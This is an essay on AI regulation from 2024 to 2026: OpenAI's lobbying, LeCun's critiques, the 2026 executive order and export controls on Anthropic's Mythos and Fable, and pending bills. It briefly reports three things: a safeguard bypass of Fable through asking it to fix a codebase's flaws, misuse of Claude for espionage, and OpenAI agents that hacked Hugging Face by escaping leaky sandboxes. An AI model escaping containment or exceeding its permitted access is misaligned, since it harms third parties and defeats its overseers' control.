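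In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models. The bill did not require a licence, and it covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if they failed to take reasonable care and serious harm followed. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Anthropic judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because its fixed compute threshold would miss smaller models that might prove just as dangerous.

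Opposing a state bill is compatible with wanting a federal licence, but Altman's Senate testimony in May 2025 is harder to reconcile with that aim. He did not renew his request for a licence and asked instead for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Goldman noted that his testimony lacked the references to AI safety that had filled his 2023 appearance. The Washington Post reported that he called a requirement for government approval before the release of powerful models "disastrous" for America's lead. He had proposed something close to that requirement in 2023, when he wanted models to pass tests before deployment.

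The competitive threat had meanwhile grown, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model near the frontier, in January 2025. If Altman had been following a steady plan to shut out open-weight competitors through licensing, he would have had reason to lobby harder for it at that point, but he did the opposite.

Altman's conduct fits a company that pursues whatever suits it at the time. In 2023 senators were eager to regulate, and a company that helped design the rules could expect tolerable ones. By 2025 the Trump administration had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the senators at Altman's hearing that year wanted to beat China. Altman may also have sincerely changed his mind, since he had warned in 2023 that an agency might let China move ahead. His public record doesn't show which explanation is right, but it makes the charge that OpenAI ran a lasting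 campaign for licences hard to support.

### LeCun on SB 1047 and Anthropic

LeCun also opposed SB 1047, again preferring rules on applications. He argued that developers would stop releasing models openly if they were liable for what other people did with them, and that startups and university research would suffer. Ball later expanded on this argument, reasoning that a company that keeps its model closed can always take more precautions than one that publishes the weights, so a court deciding whether a developer was careful enough will tend to find against open release. This objection does not depend on anyone's motives and applies as much to a liability law as to a licence.

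The accusation of capture returned in November 2025, aimed at Anthropic. The company had disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to automate much of an espionage campaign. When Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, responded by calling for urgent regulation, LeCun reportedly told him on X that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him. LeCun said they were using dubious studies to scare the public so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

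Neither side could easily use the incident as evidence. The hackers had used a closed model, so keeping weights secret had not prevented the attack. But Anthropic could detect the group and close its accounts, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running a downloaded copy.

David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, had made the same charge against Anthropic in October. Dario Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed to Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California transparency law whose main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. For those companies, the $5 million cost in the worked example would be less than 1% of revenue. A revenue threshold also continues to exempt small companies from those duties as training becomes cheaper, including any that have a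 dangerous model.

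## Government control of model releases and LeCun's response, 2026

In June 2026 the US government began deciding when companies could release their most capable models, although Congress had passed no law requiring a licence. Several analysts called this de facto licensing. LeCun and his critics could only make predictions in 2023, but now they had a real case to argue over.

### The executive order and the export controls

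In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help officials choose those partners.

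This was a capability threshold, the kind Altman had preferred in 2023. But because the tests are classified, a developer has to ask the government whether its model exceeds the threshold.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. This disclaimer applies only to that section, so it did not limit the government's use of other powers.

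Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department did so, sending Anthropic an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including those employed by the company, from using Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export controls of its kind.

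In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that no developer could yet make safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic had received the government's evidence only verbally, so outsiders could not check either side's account. The company still supported giving government the power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

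The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access began to return on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

By then OpenAI had run into the same concern. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners, and the government had to approve each customer (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI wrote that it had limited the release at the government's request and did not think such a process should become the default. Altman publicly called the change bad news. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

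No legal order had compelled OpenAI to wait. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argued that none was needed, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In his view, a government request works like a licence condition once the government has shown that it can take a model off the market.

### Rules that nobody had seen

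Dean Ball, who proposed private regulators in 2025, had argued when Trump signed the order that it really created an involuntary approval system. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026), he considered himself proved right. His main complaint was that nobody knew what a company had to do to get permission, and he suspected that the administration didn't know either. Ball had already announced, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he was going to work for OpenAI, one of the companies affected. Conner, who had no such tie, reached a similar conclusion.

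Zvi Mowshowitz, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, disagreed with Ball about the cause. He pointed out that the voluntary framework did not yet exist when the government intervened, and thought the White House would have acted without any order. Events support him on this point, since the Commerce Department used export controls and the restriction on GPT-5.6 came from a request.

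The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In September Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued to enforce its request for information, as Allen (2026) explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In October Conner (2026) was still asking, in the legal publication Lawfare, which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*). The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information.

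### The effect on competition

LeCun had predicted that licensing would protect the leading companies. The government first stopped Anthropic, whose chief executive LeCun had accused of attempting regulatory capture, and then OpenAI. Neither company would have designed these controls for its own benefit. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry longed for a return to Biden's style of regulation.

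Delay was expensive too. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, Anthropic's 19 days without Fable would be about 16% of it, and OpenAI's 12-day wait would be 10%.

This is good evidence against the idea that the leading companies controlled the regulator, but weaker evidence against LeCun's claim about effects, because a rule can hurt the leaders and still hurt a newcomer more. A large company can sell its older models while it waits for permission to release the next one. A startup may have only one product, and if the requirements are secret, it cannot tell its investors when that product will go on sale.

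Incumbents also have better access to officials. Axios reported, in articles including *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), that Altman met people at the White House in early June and discussed GPT-5.6 with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, two days before its release. A founder with a dozen employees would struggle to get such access. The choice of early customers also matters because each of the 20 or so partners could use the new model while its competitors waited. In Just Security in June, J. Benton Heath advised readers to focus less on how the order would restrict industry and more on how it would empower industry and the White House together.

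Conner worried that a president could show outright favouritism by holding back one company's model and clearing that of a competitor, perhaps one in which his family had invested. He offered this as a hypothetical, and it is unclear whether favouritism explains the events of June. Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department in court, which made it look like a target. But the limits on GPT-5.6 suggested a wider policy, as Lee (2026) argued in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $26 million to a political committee that supports Trump, and OpenAI still had to wait, though for less time than Anthropic and without having to withdraw a product.

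LeCun cared most about open-weight developers, but we can learn little about them from the June controls because Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 were all closed models. Mowshowitz expected open models to match Mythos at hacking within about a year. He thought the government could keep most businesses from using such a model, but could not stop a determined person from running it at home. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concluded that a series of court rulings had left the government only a narrow way to regulate open weights.

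### Altman's requests in 2026

Altman was in Washington the week Trump signed the order. He urged Congress to reject any requirement for government approval before a model's release and instead to fund more testing at the Commerce Department, with more scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, summed up the request as capacity to evaluate models without authority to block them. Altman had wanted both in 2023, but his 2026 position is consistent with his 2025 Senate testimony.

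In July the debate turned to open models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model, and officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. Brockman told reporters that OpenAI believed in access and that "having more models is a good thing", though Fortune (2026) noted that he did not directly oppose a ban. The next day, 24 July, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, shared an open letter against premature restrictions on open weights. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, connected the letter to the release of Kimi K3.

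Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies among the original signatories, including Microsoft and Palantir. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives the number as 235 by early August. The signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. OpenAI was missing from the first list but signed later, as TechRadar also reported.

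OpenAI's signature is consistent with the exemption for open-source developers that Altman had described in 2023. LeCun had treated such assurances as insincere, and the signature does not prove him wrong, since signing a letter is easy and OpenAI joined only after others had taken the lead. But it is some evidence against his view, because the government was already considering a ban on some of OpenAI's open competitors and the company passed up an obvious chance to push for one.

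OpenAI's position changed again in September, when it asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called for common protocols for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting, and written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. He also wanted mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment, which would check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, observed that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

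Most of this was in Altman's 2023 proposal, but the new list had no agency that could grant or revoke a licence. It is unclear who would decide that a model had passed a gate. If the developer decides, the gate only requires the developer to test the model, but if the government decides, it is the approval requirement that Altman had asked Congress to reject three months earlier.

A few days later Lehane supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would make the largest AI companies submit their models to independent audits. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

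On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further in one respect, proposing that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and that nobody pass a limit without first showing adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The idea recalls the high threshold in their 2023 post on superintelligence. But an agreement binds only the companies that join, whereas a licensing requirement binds everyone who crosses the threshold, including newcomers. Such an agreement would also let a few competitors decide together how fast to advance, which should worry anyone who shares LeCun's concern about concentrated power.

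### LeCun after Meta

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, a Paris company that raised about €1 billion. It is developing world models, which learn from images, sound and sensor data as well as text to predict the results of actions. LeCun no longer had Meta's strategy to defend, but he had a new commercial interest, because AMI Labs is a bet that language models will prove to be a limited technology.

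At the VivaTech trade fair in June, LeCun condemned the restrictions on Fable and Mythos. Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, reported that he compared them to banning the printing press and accused the government of medieval practices. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said. He was defending public access to the products of a company he had attacked for years, which suggests that his objection to such controls is sincere. But the comparison has a weakness. A book can teach a reader how to break into a computer, but the reader still has to do it. Mythos worried the government because it could do much of that work.

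LeCun brought up the printing press again in a speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He thought people in industry and academia had greatly overstated the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons. He called restricting access on security grounds "medieval obscurantism" and considered it a greater threat to democracy than the misuse it was supposed to prevent.

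In the speech, LeCun also offered a practical solution to an old problem with his position, which was that open development depended on a few large companies paying for training. He described Project Tapestry, in which countries, universities and companies would train one model together. Each participant would keep its own data and computers and share only the model's parameters. He admitted that he had tried and failed to interest Meta's leaders in the idea. A training licence would suit this arrangement badly, because no single developer could apply for it or take responsibility for the finished model.

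On 22 November LeCun reposted a video of Dario Amodei testifying to Congress. He accused Amodei of exaggerating AI's dangers since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to get open models outlawed and keep control for himself. The video came from a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, according to 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese news report. Amodei had told the senators that a company can monitor a model it controls and cut off a user, but can do neither once it releases the model openly. He warned that this could lead somewhere very dangerous.

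The GPT-2 example has some merit. OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, at first withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to produce false news. Researchers at Cornell later rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, and that of a version half its size at 6.72, so withholding the larger one achieved little. But this mistaken judgement about one model isn't evidence about Amodei's motives or about models that can attack a network.

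Amodei had already answered the accusation in July. Constantin (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* as calling open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and limits on chip exports and industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs.

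LeCun was wrong to describe Amodei's policy as a ban on open models, but whether it would have that effect depends on the test that models must pass. Open developers can meet a standard that requires a model to lack dangerous abilities. But if a dangerous model can pass because its safeguards are strong, closed developers have an advantage, since anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it to remove the safeguards.

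### LeCun's technical forecasts

In 2023 LeCun said language models could not plan, and he expected developers to almost entirely abandon them within a few years. Three years later, the leading companies still build their strongest systems on them. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported that public models could succeed about half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, which is long enough to require planning.

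LeCun told the UN audience that language models are smart only in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer, and that there they "can invent new things a little bit". By October that description was too modest. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation, and one expert called its construction completely new. AI systems have also done well outside those two fields. In September they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people, according to AFP.

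LeCun's exceptions also include hacking, the ability that led to the June controls, because it is largely programming and an attacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network, so the result does not predict how an attack on a well-guarded company would go. But it does show that dangerous capability is no longer remote in at least one field.

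LeCun's claim about the physical world has held up better. He pointed out that AI systems able to pass a bar exam had not led to domestic robots, and he did not expect human-level intelligence within two or three years. But a government can decide whether to control hacking tools before domestic robots exist.

LeCun blamed poor security for the year's incidents with rogue AI agents. In July, agents run by OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an interview with Fortune on 1 October in which LeCun had "zero concerns" about such events. He said the agents had done what people asked of them, but the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents entirely preventable and said many laboratories lacked a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

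LeCun may be right that better containment would have stopped the agents. But this explanation fits poorly with his preference for regulating only products, since the agents caused harm from inside a developer's own test environment. If many laboratories cannot make their test environments secure, that is a reason to have outsiders inspect them.

### Bills before Congress

By December Congress was considering several ways to replace improvised control with law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published on 4 December, covered the MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so it comes closest to what Altman requested in 2023 and opposed in June 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require audits of the largest companies, so LeCun's objection about startups applies less to that part of the bill.

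Some critics who favour regulation share LeCun's suspicion of the AI companies. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) calls Trump a fool for thinking that AI needed no rules, but does not want to leave the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI. The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout also wants regulation, though not on the companies' terms. LeCun sees the risk of regulatory capture as a reason to keep government away from research and release, while Noah and Teachout see it as a reason for legislators to write the rules without taking them from the industry.

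Conner recommends that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily. The president would have to disclose the restriction, the developer could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. The same protections would apply to open-weight models.
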